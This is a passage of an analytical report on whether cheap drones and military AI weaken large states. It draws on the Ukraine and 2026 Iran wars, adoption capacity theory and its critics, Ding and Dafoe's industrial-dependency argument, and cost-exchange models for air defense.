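# Does Low-Cost AI Shift Military Advantage Away from Large States?

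## What it would mean for cheap AI to weaken large states

A Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000. An advanced Patriot interceptor, one of the missiles that defenders fire to stop it, costs about $4 million. Horowitz and Kahn compared these prices in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* in March 2026, early in a war in which Iran answered US and Israeli air strikes with thousands of drones and a declining number of ballistic missiles.

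The Shahed is a one-way attack drone. The same two analysts wrote in Asia Times that Russia and Ukraine have fired millions of such drones at each other since 2022. The smallest cost a few hundred dollars, and a growing number carry software that can steer them onto a target without a human pilot. Many analysts conclude from these prices that a big defense budget now buys less, and that advantage is moving toward states that could never afford a fleet of stealth fighters.

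In this report, military advantage means a state's ability to get its way by force against a given opponent. A large state is one whose defense budget is large relative to that opponent's, whatever its territory or population, as with Russia against Ukraine or the United States against Iran. A cheap drone that wrecks an expensive radar is a good trade for its owner, but it gives the owner a military advantage only if losing the radar changes what one side can make the other do.

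### Parity, denial and cost imposition

People who hold that cheap weapons favor the weak may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

The boldest claim is parity, meaning that a weaker state can now do to a stronger one roughly what the stronger can do to it. Evidence for parity would include weaker states taking and holding ground, controlling the air, or breaking an enemy's army at roughly equal loss. Over many wars, defense budgets should also become a weaker predictor of victory. Owning the same kind of weapon falls well short of parity. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made this distinction when he spoke to Lindsay in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. He said the typical one-way attack drone is not as good as a Tomahawk, the $2 million American cruise missile, but almost any country can now get a simple version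 of the capability.

Denial is the narrower claim that a weaker state, though unable to match a stronger one, can stop it from achieving its aim, such as taking a city or keeping a sea lane open. Evidence for denial would be a large state that made a serious attempt, with forces that would once have been enough, and failed. The failure would also have to be caused by cheap weapons, since terrain, bad planning and foreign help have all stopped strong armies before.

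Cost imposition is the least demanding sense in which cheap AI could weaken a large state. The state still achieves its aim, but it spends more money, suffers more casualties, depletes its munitions or has to leave bases. Evidence for this would be a large state that still wins while these losses grow. Horowitz's example is the Red Sea, where the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 each, launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. He thought a very rich country could afford that exchange against the Houthis but not against China.

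Denial and cost imposition are hard to tell apart in practice, as the 2026 war with Iran shows. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), by Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, describes two simultaneous air wars. The United States won the one above 20,000 feet, gaining air superiority over large parts of Iran and sinking much of the Iranian navy. Near the surface, Iranian drones and missiles kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to shipping. This account doesn't support parity. The closed strait looks like denial, but the mechanism Bremer and Grieco describe is cost imposition. Iran was fighting for its regime's survival and could absorb devastation, while the United States had limited interests at stake and a public watching gas prices. Against a large state with more to lose, the same drones might only have increased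 its losses without preventing it from winning.

Bremer and Grieco also list what the United States lacked, including aircraft that can loiter at low altitude and carry many shots, mobile air defenses, and interceptors cheap enough to mass-produce. If they are right, the denial was partly a result of what the United States had bought, and a large state can change what it buys. To show that large states have permanently lost military advantage, one would need cases in which a large state had bought the right defenses and still failed.

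### The weapons, by size, price and job

"Drone" covers machines with little in common. The simplest way to sort them is by weight. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) uses three classes: under 150 kilograms, 150 to 600, and above 600. But weight alone would put a camera quadcopter in the same class as a small drone that explodes on a truck. Horowitz and Kahn sort drones by the job they take over from an older weapon and by how attritable they are, meaning whether their owner can accept losing them routinely.

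| Class | Example | Price | Job it takes over | Attritable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical surveillance drone | Small quadcopter | Low | Short-range scouting | Yes |
| FPV (first-person-view) drone, steered by an operator who sees through its camera | Ukrainian drones built from commercial parts | From a few hundred dollars | Artillery | Yes |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | Iran's Shahed-136, Russia's Geran-2, the US LUCAS | About $20,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed | Cruise missiles | Yes |
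| MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone | Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 | Millions of dollars | Surveillance aircraft, attack helicopters, close air support | Only at a painful price |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | "Loyal wingman" drones | Highest of the five | Support for crewed fighters | Least of the five |

Evidence about one row does not apply to the next. A TB2 costs much less than a fighter jet but far more than a Shahed, and unlike a Shahed, it is meant to be reused. Calcara and colleagues study only MALE drones, all in the heaviest weight class, so their findings about the TB2 do not show what a thousand Shaheds could do.

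The same spread of prices exists at sea. Ukraine has used small explosive boats in the Black Sea, while the uncrewed US test ship Defiant is cheap only by naval standards. It costs about $25 million before weapons or mission systems, according to Horowitz (2026) in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*.

### How much AI the weapons carry

Cheap drones often use very little AI. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, navigating largely by satellite. Horowitz told Lindsay that precision guidance of this general kind is about fifty years old. It works against buildings, ports and parked aircraft, but not against a truck that has driven off. It is also vulnerable to electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio links, radar and navigation. A basic FPV drone carries no more AI than a Shahed. Its pilot sees and steers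 through either a radio link, which jamming can break, or a fiber-optic cable, which limits range to about 20 kilometers.

Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the video image, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers toward it, even if the radio link is lost. Trench Art dates the start of its large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range fixed-wing drones. RBC-Ukraine put the price of one such module, the TFL-1, at $50 to $100 in November 2025, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. The Strategist later gave $150 for the cheapest version. At either price, a poor state that can buy the drones can also buy the AI for them.

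With autonomous target selection, software finds the target and decides to attack it. Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Observers have seen it fly through jamming, pick targets independently and coordinate with other drones by visual markings, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Even so, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that does the entire job, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Similarly, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that what exists is "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and assisted navigation.

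Some military AI runs outside the weapon and helps commanders choose targets. Milley and Schmidt (2024) report in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that models help Ukraine predict where to strike. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of human labor in analyzing sound and text for intelligence. This kind of AI could well favor large states, which own more of the satellites and aircraft that supply its data. But combat experience also counts. Britain is helping to pay for a Ukrainian AI center, and in return Ukraine is offering its database of battlefield drone footage, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet with Ukrainian government backing.

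The contrast between a Shahed and a Patriot comes from cheap manufacture, satellite navigation and large numbers, and has very little to do with AI. AI matters more at the front line, where terminal guidance lets a small drone get through jamming that would otherwise stop it.

### Hammes's argument and precise mass

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine at the National Defense University, argued for a shift well before Ukraine had much of a drone industry. In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, Hammes (2016) uses the battleship as a precedent. Between 1914 and 1941, navies spent heavily on battleships but got only a better version of the same ship. Displacement grew from 27,000 tons in the American New York class to 71,660 in Japan's Yamato class, and the largest guns grew from 14 inches to 18. Modest spending on aircraft, a young technology that civilian builders were improving fast,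 brought huge gains, and by mid-1942 aircraft had made battleships nearly irrelevant. Hammes expected small, smart and cheap weapons to do the same to today's few and very capable ships and aircraft.

In his account, 3D printing would supply the numbers, since a factory with 100 fast printers could make 10,000 drone bodies a day. New explosives would let a small drone hit harder, and a few ounces would be enough against aircraft or fuel trucks because the target itself would supply the rest of the explosive energy. The scheme depended on AI, because a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam, and drones that need no pilots can fly in numbers that no army could train pilots for. As an early sign, he pointed to a Chinese truck with a crew of two that carries 18 Israeli-made Harpy drones. An advanced version of the drone could already search for targets by itself.

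All three claims appear in the paper. Hammes writes that smaller powers are gaining capabilities that were once "the preserve of major powers", which sounds like parity. His forecast that drone swarms would make defense dominant, much as firepower did between 1863 and 1917, is a claim about denial. On trade, he claims only cost imposition. He concedes that drones could not stop shipping but says that damage to a few vessels would raise insurance rates. He closes by asking whether an American intervention would still be worthwhile once the enemy can strike back outside the theater. He argues better for denial and cost imposition than for anything like parity, which he supports mostly with prototypes, including a $9 drone body and a $2,500 printed aircraft guided by an Android phone.

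Horowitz's restatement leaves out the exotic explosives and relies less on printing. He uses the term "precise mass" for the use of cheap, accurate weapons and sensors in large numbers, which he attributes to commercial manufacturing, the spread of precision guidance, and advances in AI and autonomy. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why precise mass took so long to arrive. Precision strike used to require expensive equipment: satellites or aircraft to find a target, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, and a guided munition. It also required trained people and a doctrine for using the equipment as one system. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight such technologies and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Commercial satellites and cheap guidance have since made basic precision strike available to Iran and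 the Houthis.

The two versions differ on how much AI matters. Hammes thinks autonomy is what makes the other technologies dangerous. Horowitz treats it as one factor among several, and he told Lindsay that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch precision weapons, "as Ukraine frankly shows". The evidence so far supports Horowitz, because the long-range drones that strained air defenses in 2026 didn't need the kind of autonomy Hammes had in mind.

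Precise mass also does not necessarily make large states lose. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (QOSHE, 2026) gives the strongest form of the thesis, that warfare by small, technologically restricted actors is now "achievable and repeatable as never before". But the same article opens with the United States firing LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, at Iran, and it gives Russia's target for 2026 as up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day. Horowitz and Kahn think the most powerful countries could gain as much as anyone if they made the investment. A weapon that every state can build may leave the ranking of states unchanged, or even favor the state with the most factories.

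Calcara and colleagues reply that drones do not cancel the advantages of strong militaries, because drones are vulnerable to air defense and electronic warfare and need costly supporting systems and highly trained people. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) suggest that drones may seem dominant because the armies facing them have failed as institutions and cannot carry out combined-arms operations.

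### Why Ukraine and Iran say little about very small states

Both sides of this argument draw on Ukraine and Iran, and neither country is small or helpless. Ukraine's economy ranks about 57th in the world, and by late 2024 the country could make four million drones a year. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and has around 500 manufacturers now. It has also used American Patriots and other foreign weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz call Iran a middle-tier power at best, but it designed the Shahed, builds drones by the tens of thousands, and had years to refine its methods through the Houthis and Iraqi militias. The Houthis are the weakest of the usual examples, and they depend on Iranian technology.

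The case that cheap AI helps very small states rests mostly on argument rather than wartime evidence. Hammes (2019), in *The Melians' Revenge*, proposed that the Baltic states could deter Russia at modest cost with autonomous drones, missiles and improvised explosives, especially in combination with what other NATO members would bring. No war has tested this proposal. Ukraine built most of its drone industry after the invasion began, while its forces held the front, but a country the size of Estonia might have to fight with whatever it had on the first day. In the 2026 war, the small states were mainly targets of drones and missiles. By March 2 the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 Iranian drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it, and the Gulf states were running short of interceptors within days.

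## Theory: why some military technologies spread and others do not

Few countries have fought with large numbers of cheap drones, so claims about the others rest on theory. Political scientists ask more generally which states manage to copy a new way of fighting, how long that takes, and who ends up stronger. The best-known answer is adoption capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) built in *The Diffusion of Military Power* from the histories of battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. The book came out before the drone wars of the 2020s, so Horowitz can't have fitted the theory to them.

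### Money and organizational change

The theory covers what Horowitz calls major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading militaries fight that help them get more power from the resources they have. A new machine alone does not qualify. Britain had an aircraft carrier in 1918, but other navies later developed carrier warfare, including the training and doctrine that let a fleet strike from the air.

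At some point a state uses the innovation in a way that shows others roughly what it can do, as happened with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states can then try to copy the innovation or counter it. They can also ally with the innovator, ally against it, or stay neutral.

The amount of money a state needs to copy a military technology depends mainly on the price of each unit, but also on whether the underlying technology has civilian buyers. Stealth has none, so a state that wants it must pay for all the research, and very few have succeeded. By contrast, railway companies built dense networks to move goods, and armies could use them too.

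The state also needs organizational capital, which is roughly a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. An innovation requires a lot of organizational capital when it disrupts what the military sees as its critical task or lowers the status of the people in charge. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), gives the example of the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate and which hesitated to invest in uncrewed aircraft. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with software, was easier to introduce because it threatened no high-status job.

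Horowitz measures organizational capital in three ways, according to *Book Review*, a critique of the theory in the Yale Review of International Studies. He reads internal documents to see how broadly a military defines its task. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the Army does, so they should adapt more easily. He checks budgets to see how much a military spends on experiments. He also counts the years since the last regime change or major defeat, on the assumption that older organizations are more rigid. Losing a war makes a military "young", presumably because defeat discredits old habits and the people who held them.

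In this theory, a state with money *F* and organizational capital *O* can successfully adopt an innovation that requires *f* and *o* only if *F* ≥ *f* and *O* ≥ *o*. When *f* or *o* is higher, fewer states try, fewer succeed, and the innovation spreads more slowly. A big defense budget guarantees only that *F* is large. It can fund experiments, but it does not make admirals give up their ships. An old and successful military may have a smaller *O* than a poorer rival, which is how a large state can lose ground to a smaller one.

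### Who gains under each combination

Innovations can be cheap or expensive, and easy or hard to organize around. Lin-Greenberg's MIT course *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024) gives an example of each combination.

Chemical weapons were cheap and required little military reorganization. Almost any state can afford such a weapon and make the changes needed to use it, so the inventor's lead is short and the balance of power changes little.

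Nuclear weapons were expensive, but armed forces did not have to reorganize to use them. Access to such weapons depends on wealth, so existing powers gain a larger advantage. That advantage can shrink over time. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that nuclear programs became less expensive as information spread and more scientists gained experience, which made them affordable to new adopters.

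Blitzkrieg and suicide bombing cost little but required deep organizational change. This combination is the worst for a large state because many rivals can afford the innovation, and the few that can reorganize around it are not necessarily rich. Those few also keep their lead longer because the innovation is hard to copy.

Carrier warfare was expensive and hard to organize. It spread slowly and gave its first users a long lead, but only very wealthy states could compete.

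Cheap drones have a low financial cost (*f*), but the organizational change they require (*o*) depends on what a state wants to do with them. A crew can enter coordinates into a Shahed and launch it at a fuel depot without reorganizing anything, so basic one-way attack drones are similar to chemical weapons in this respect. If fighting well with thousands of FPV drones takes new units, new training and constant technical changes to beat jamming, then FPV warfare is more like blitzkrieg. Under this theory, large states are most threatened in the FPV case, and only if their rivals reorganize and they do not.

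The "small effect" of a cheap and easy weapon refers only to how little its inventor gains over the states that copy it. When a capability that only rich states had becomes cheap, as precision strike has, those states still lose their monopoly, even if no newcomer gets ahead of another. The spread of the Shahed could therefore weaken large states without giving any small state a lead, which would look more like denial or cost imposition than parity.

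### Aircraft carriers and Prussian railways

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier when it was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships. It saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. Battleship admirals ran the fleet, and carriers that could attack on their own would make their ships less important. The United States and Japan were rising naval powers with less invested in battleships, and they recognized that carriers could be a striking force. Britain had the money and the invention, but its navy did not make the organizational changes needed to use carriers this way.

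Carriers were hard to operate even after navies knew the right way to use them. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. According to Horowitz's 2018 article, the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to do them well. Carrier operations are difficult because a navy must run the ship, launch and recover its planes, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet, all at once.

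Most countries never tried to adopt carrier warfare. Chavez quotes the 2010 book as saying that they found submarines and anti-ship missiles "a vastly more preferred strategy". A weaker state can reduce the value of an expensive innovation without adopting it. People now hope cheap drones will do this to tanks and warships, but large states can counter drones too. The theory treats countering as one possible response, but its double test covers only copying, so we can't use it to predict whose countermeasures will work.

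Old equipment can also be a burden. Britain's Dreadnought was far superior to all earlier battleships, including Britain's own. Germany, which had been weaker at sea, gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

Prussia shows how a state can gain from technology that everyone has. Every country in Europe gained access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century. The Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate large forces quickly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same. Because commercial companies were building railroads everywhere, no country could keep an advantage in the railroads themselves, and Prussia's lead came from how its army used them.

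Prussia was already one of Europe's great powers, and the United States and Japan had industries that could build fleets. These examples support Horowitz's claim that organization can change the ranking among the strongest military powers, but they are weak evidence that a small state like Estonia could rise the same way.

### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

The theory needs some adjustment to apply to AI. It deals with innovations that somebody has already demonstrated, and in 2018 Horowitz thought no use of AI in war yet qualified. He also saw AI as an "enabler", more like electricity or the combustion engine than a submarine, because it can be built into so many other things.

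Training a complex AI model takes a lot of computing hardware, but running the finished model takes much less, and people can copy, publish or steal it. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a human pilots remotely. A version that piloted itself would look the same from outside because only the software would differ. A state that could never afford to train a complex model might still be able to use one. The spread of military AI therefore depends heavily on how closely the AI that militaries want resembles the AI that companies already build for commercial use.

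In the dual-use scenario, military and civilian AI are closely related. Companies in many countries have a profit motive to copy the leading companies, some of which give their work away, as Google did with its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015. Governments can then buy from their own companies, first-mover advantages shrink, and the gap in military capability could narrow between the United States and China, and among other states. Horowitz expects the competition to resemble that of the late 19th century, when half a dozen countries competed in steel and chemicals, rather than a two-country space race.

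If nobody can stay ahead in quality, states have a reason to compete in quantity. They can also compete in organization. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and airplanes, but Germany had a better idea of how to use them together and defeated France.

The dual-use scenario helps some countries more than others. In Horowitz's account, the likely winners include Singapore, a wealthy country that has invested in AI, and other wealthy countries, such as Australia, that have few potential recruits and would like machines to do some of the work of soldiers.

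In the military-only scenario, the most important uses of AI have no civilian equivalent. Horowitz's main example is battle management, in which algorithms coordinate a whole operation at machine speed. Few companies need this. Some parts may be classified, and the system has to keep working while an enemy jams, hacks and deceives it. Even image recognition, which companies do use, may need so much hardening for combat that the civilian version is of limited help. Other states would have to steal the technology or infer how it works from what they can observe.

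Both *f* and *o* are then high, as they were for the carrier. Horowitz expects no general leveling because the high *f* keeps most countries out and leaves the competition to leading militaries such as those of the United States, China and Russia. He still expects disruption among them because *o* is also high. They can all pay, so the outcome depends on which one reorganizes around the software, promotes officers who understand it, and trusts it enough to use it. The leading power runs the greatest risk, because a military that thinks it is ahead sees little reason to change. China might develop battle-management algorithms sooner, or be more willing to use them, and gain power in the Asia-Pacific, but that would not help states such as Vietnam or Estonia.

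Horowitz did not choose between the dual-use and military-only scenarios, and both now look partly right. Cheap terminal guidance modules fit the dual-use scenario, while software that combines satellite and aircraft data to direct a campaign is closer to the military-only one. He also thought the best near-term use of AI might be to improve existing ships and planes, which would help whoever already owns them.

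AI may change *o* as well as *f*. Terminal guidance should reduce the skill each pilot needs, so an army can train pilots faster. Battle management has the opposite effect because it requires new specialties and promotion rules. Cheap AI could therefore make simple drone warfare easier for everybody while complex drone warfare stays hard. Simple drone warfare would spread even without onboard AI, because the drones themselves are cheap.

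### Gilli and Gilli: a drone needs more than a buyer

Political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubt that military hardware spreads as easily as most of their colleagues assume. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016), they argue that advanced weapons are hard to design and build, and that drones are also hard to use well because they need organizational and infrastructural support. They tested this on surveillance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, and found that even rich countries had struggled with them.

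The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that even if more than 80 countries had advanced drones and all the support they need, the drones would still be vulnerable to simple countermeasures such as rifle shots and off-the-shelf software. It concluded that the spread of drones was unlikely to have "any sustained effects on international stability".

The war in Ukraine has shown that the prediction that industrial barriers would limit the spread of drones was wrong. The argument was developed before cheap drones existed in such numbers, since Anderson (2014) was already introducing a draft of the paper in *Readings* in June 2014. The industrial barrier was real for combat drones that had to perform like aircraft, but it is much lower for first-person-view (FPV) drones that a workshop builds from commercial parts. Vulnerability also matters less when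 a drone is cheap enough to lose.

The argument about support has held up better, and it exposes a weakness in adoption capacity theory. Horowitz measures financial demands mainly by unit cost, but a drone's price excludes the cost of the people who find the target, the communications that carry the video and the training of the crew. If these cost far more than the drone, then *f* is the price of the whole system, and comparing the price of a Shahed with that of a Patriot interceptor understates the cost of war. States that already own the rest of the system would then benefit most from cheap drones.

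Support can also come from abroad. Commercial satellite images are for sale, and a patron can supply designs and intelligence, as Iran has done for the Houthis. The barriers the Gillis describe are therefore highest for a state with neither money nor a patron. They are also lower for attacks on fixed targets, where a map provides much of the information needed, than for attacks on moving forces.

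The Gillis accept that organization matters, and they credit Horowitz's work for their own argument about drones. They disagree with him about the evidence for his theory and about how much the commercial market lowers the barriers.

### Ding: power follows broad use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, starts from the economics of general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefit only when people change other things to suit them. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

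In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect a general-purpose technology to take decades to affect a military, through many small uses and through higher productivity in the factories that supply it. Civilian industry drives most of the improvement, so the militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology should gain the most. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

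Ding and Dafoe's main case is electricity between the mid-1800s and the First World War. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, faster and more accurate gunfire, and radio. By 1914, about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central director. Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and it could not use electricity as widely as Britain did. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether Russia was just slow to adopt all new technology, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' record on submarines, which were an important new weapon of the same period but had a narrower range of uses.

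Ding and Dafoe use this case to answer Horowitz, who reasoned that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow military gaps, though they acknowledge that this was only one of his scenarios. They reply that electrifying a navy takes more than acquiring a single dynamo. By the same reasoning, a state that quickly buys guidance modules for one weapon can look like a fast follower and still fall behind in using AI for logistics, maintenance, intelligence and production.

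Ding's later work extends the point to whole economies. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than which state invented them. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) called this ability diffusion capacity and distinguished it from innovation capacity. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into these two categories. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. The Soviet Union was also weaker at diffusion than at innovation, and observers who looked only at its inventions overrated it.

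These are civilian measures from several years ago, and Ding told the senators that his argument applied less to military power than to economic growth. The argument also concerns change over decades, while a war lasts a few years. A narrow use of AI, such as terminal guidance on an FPV drone, may be enough to stop an armored attack long before either army has transformed itself. So Horowitz could be right about a single cheap weapon while Ding and Dafoe are right about AI as a whole.

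A strong AI industry helps a military only if the military can draw on it. The United States has such an industry, yet *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. Ding and Dafoe's hypothesis is about militaries that can tap their industrial base, so these bottlenecks don't refute it, but they do make counting a country's AI companies a poor way to test it.

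### Inferring capacity from success

Adoption capacity theory has a circularity problem. If we infer that a military had enough organizational capital because it adopted an innovation, or too little because it didn't, the theory can fit any outcome after the fact but can't predict it. *Book Review* makes this its central criticism, arguing that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital. Age is an especially doubtful measure, since an old military may have survived because it is good at adapting. Horowitz's 2018 article warns that related arguments about culture risk tautology, because it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt something until it has tried.

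The definition of success can also predetermine the conclusion. *Book Review* objects that Horowitz's standard for adopting carrier warfare is so high that France does not meet it, despite having the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. If adoption were measured by degree, France would count as nearly successful. The same problem arises when asking whether an army has "adopted" drones, since most armies now have some.

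Suicide bombing is the case other scholars have tested most closely. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had used it, and found that younger groups were more likely to do so. He took this as evidence that older organizations are less flexible. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalyzed the case and found that it did not support the theory.

Gilli and Gilli restated their objections in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group founded in 1983 had an age of 23 and one founded in 2005 had an age of 1, even if both lasted only a year. Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These groups may have been more flexible, or they may have formed in a period when new groups wanted to carry out suicide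 attacks. Horowitz also treated every group that did not use suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to.

The Gillis then added a measure of motive: the number of armored vehicles the group's enemy had per hundred soldiers. A group facing a heavily armored opponent should have more reason to try suicide attacks. With this measure included, the age effect was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that armored vehicles are a poor measure because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that the data stopped in 2001. The Gillis conceded that their measure was imperfect, but their objection to mixing up will and ability does not depend on it.

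Ukraine and Iran took up cheap drones while facing enemies that could destroy either country by other means. Their success may reflect desperate need as much as organizational skill. The US military had much less need before 2026, so its slow start is not good evidence that it can't adapt. Comparing Russia with Ukraine is fairer, because both were fighting the same war and had strong reasons to improve.

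A cleaner test would measure capacity before the fighting starts, using indicators that do not depend on the result, such as spending on experiments, the promotion of officers with new skills, or the time it takes to change a piece of equipment. Even then, measuring only the armed forces could miss civilian contributions. An assessment of only Ukraine's general staff in 2021, for example, would have underestimated the country. *Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies*, a journal article on drone innovation, argues that civilian technology and spontaneous efforts from Ukrainian society have challenged theories that put military leaders and national strategy at the center.

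### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about states that have cheap weapons but little else. The table lists Horowitz's scenarios separately because they lead to opposite expectations for small states.

| Theory | Who should gain from cheap AI weapons | How quickly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity, dual-use AI | Many middle-sized states, especially those whose militaries reorganize easily; large states lose old monopolies | Within a few years | Many states use the weapons competently, but large states achieve their aims as easily as before |
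| Adoption capacity, military-only AI | One or more leading powers, possibly at the expense of the current leader | Slowly, with long leads | Small states soon field comparable battle-management AI |
| Gilli and Gilli | States that already have the industry, trained people and supporting systems, or a patron who supplies them | Slowly, even when the drone is cheap | States without such support repeatedly use drones to good effect against competent defenses |
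| Ding and Dafoe | States whose militaries can draw on a broad AI industry | Over decades | States with weak AI industries keep up across many military uses, and not only in one weapon |

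## Models of cost and numbers

Diffusion theories treat a weapon's price as one barrier to copying it. Models of combat address the narrower question of how much fighting strength a state gets for its money when it uses its weapons against the enemy's.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent to make it. Horowitz and Kahn use $35,000 for a Shahed and $4 million for an advanced Patriot missile, so firing one missile at one drone gives a ratio of about 114 to 1. The Coyote, a cheaper American interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot and lowers the ratio to about 3.6 to 1.

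Ukrainian interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they stop. Tom's Hardware's *US and Gulf states race for Ukrainian interceptor drones* gives a price of $1,000 to $2,000 each, while President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, quoted in Razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”*, gives $3,000 to $5,000. Across these prices, the ratio is between 0.03 and 0.14. Zelenskyy also put the cost of stopping one Shahed at about $10,000, which suggests that Ukraine uses two or three interceptors per kill and raises the ratio to about 0.3.

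The result depends heavily on what the attacker's weapon costs. News reports about the Red Sea often compare a $2 million US Navy missile with a $2,000 Houthi drone, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power center, uses costs of $30,000 to $1 million for the Houthis' drones and missiles and gets ratios between 2 and 100.

Attackers also pay for the drones that miss. Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. That is ten times the price of the single drone in the 114-to-1 calculation, but well below the roughly $1 million per target for Russia's most cost-effective missile.

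### When an expensive shot pays

Suppose an interceptor costs *c* and works with probability *p*, and the drone would otherwise do damage worth *V*. Firing is worthwhile when *pV* > *c*. At *p* = 0.9, a $4 million Patriot missile is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $4.4 million in damage. The cost-exchange ratio is 114 to 1 whether the drone is heading for an empty field or a $100 million radar, but the missile is worth firing only to protect the radar.

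*V* is the damage the defender expects, which may be less than the target is worth. If the drone has an even chance of missing, the target must be worth about $8.9 million to justify the cost of the shot.

Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by the US Army air defense officer Peter Mitchell, argues for comparing an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. When Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israel let some of the less dangerous ones through to save interceptors, which is roughly consistent with this approach. Mitchell concedes that using a Patriot missile on a $500 drone is unsustainable.

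A decision with a good cost-exchange ratio can also be a bad one. In the Red Sea, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile with its 20-millimeter gun, whose rounds probably cost less than the missile. But CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* points out that the gun's short range let the missile come within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew. Cheap interceptors are safest when the defender has time to fire again if the first shot misses.

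Suppose a drone is heading for a $10 million target. Firing a $4 million Patriot that works nine times in ten leaves an expected loss of $1 million, for a total of $5 million. If the defender first tries a $5,000 interceptor drone that works seven times in ten, and fires the Patriot only if it fails, the expected total falls to about $1.5 million and the target is more likely to survive. If better guidance software raised the cheap interceptor's success rate to nine in ten, the total would fall to about $0.5 million. Most of the saving comes from the interceptor's low price, but AI that makes it more reliable could add a good deal.

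Shooting down one drone with an expensive missile can be worthwhile, but doing so every time may be a losing policy. An attacker who sends 1,000 Shaheds spends $35 million, and a defender who fires a Patriot at each one spends $4 billion. CSIS treats air defense as a way to gain time until the defender can end the threat by other means. Horowitz and Kahn likewise see the price gap as a reason to attack the launchers.

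Under an older American rule, missile defense was not worth building if interceptors cost more than the missiles they stopped. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that this "cost effective at the margin" test assumes an adversary who knows the true cost ratio and trusts it. An attacker unsure how many missiles will get through may hold back even when the ratio favors attack.

### How a rich defender runs out

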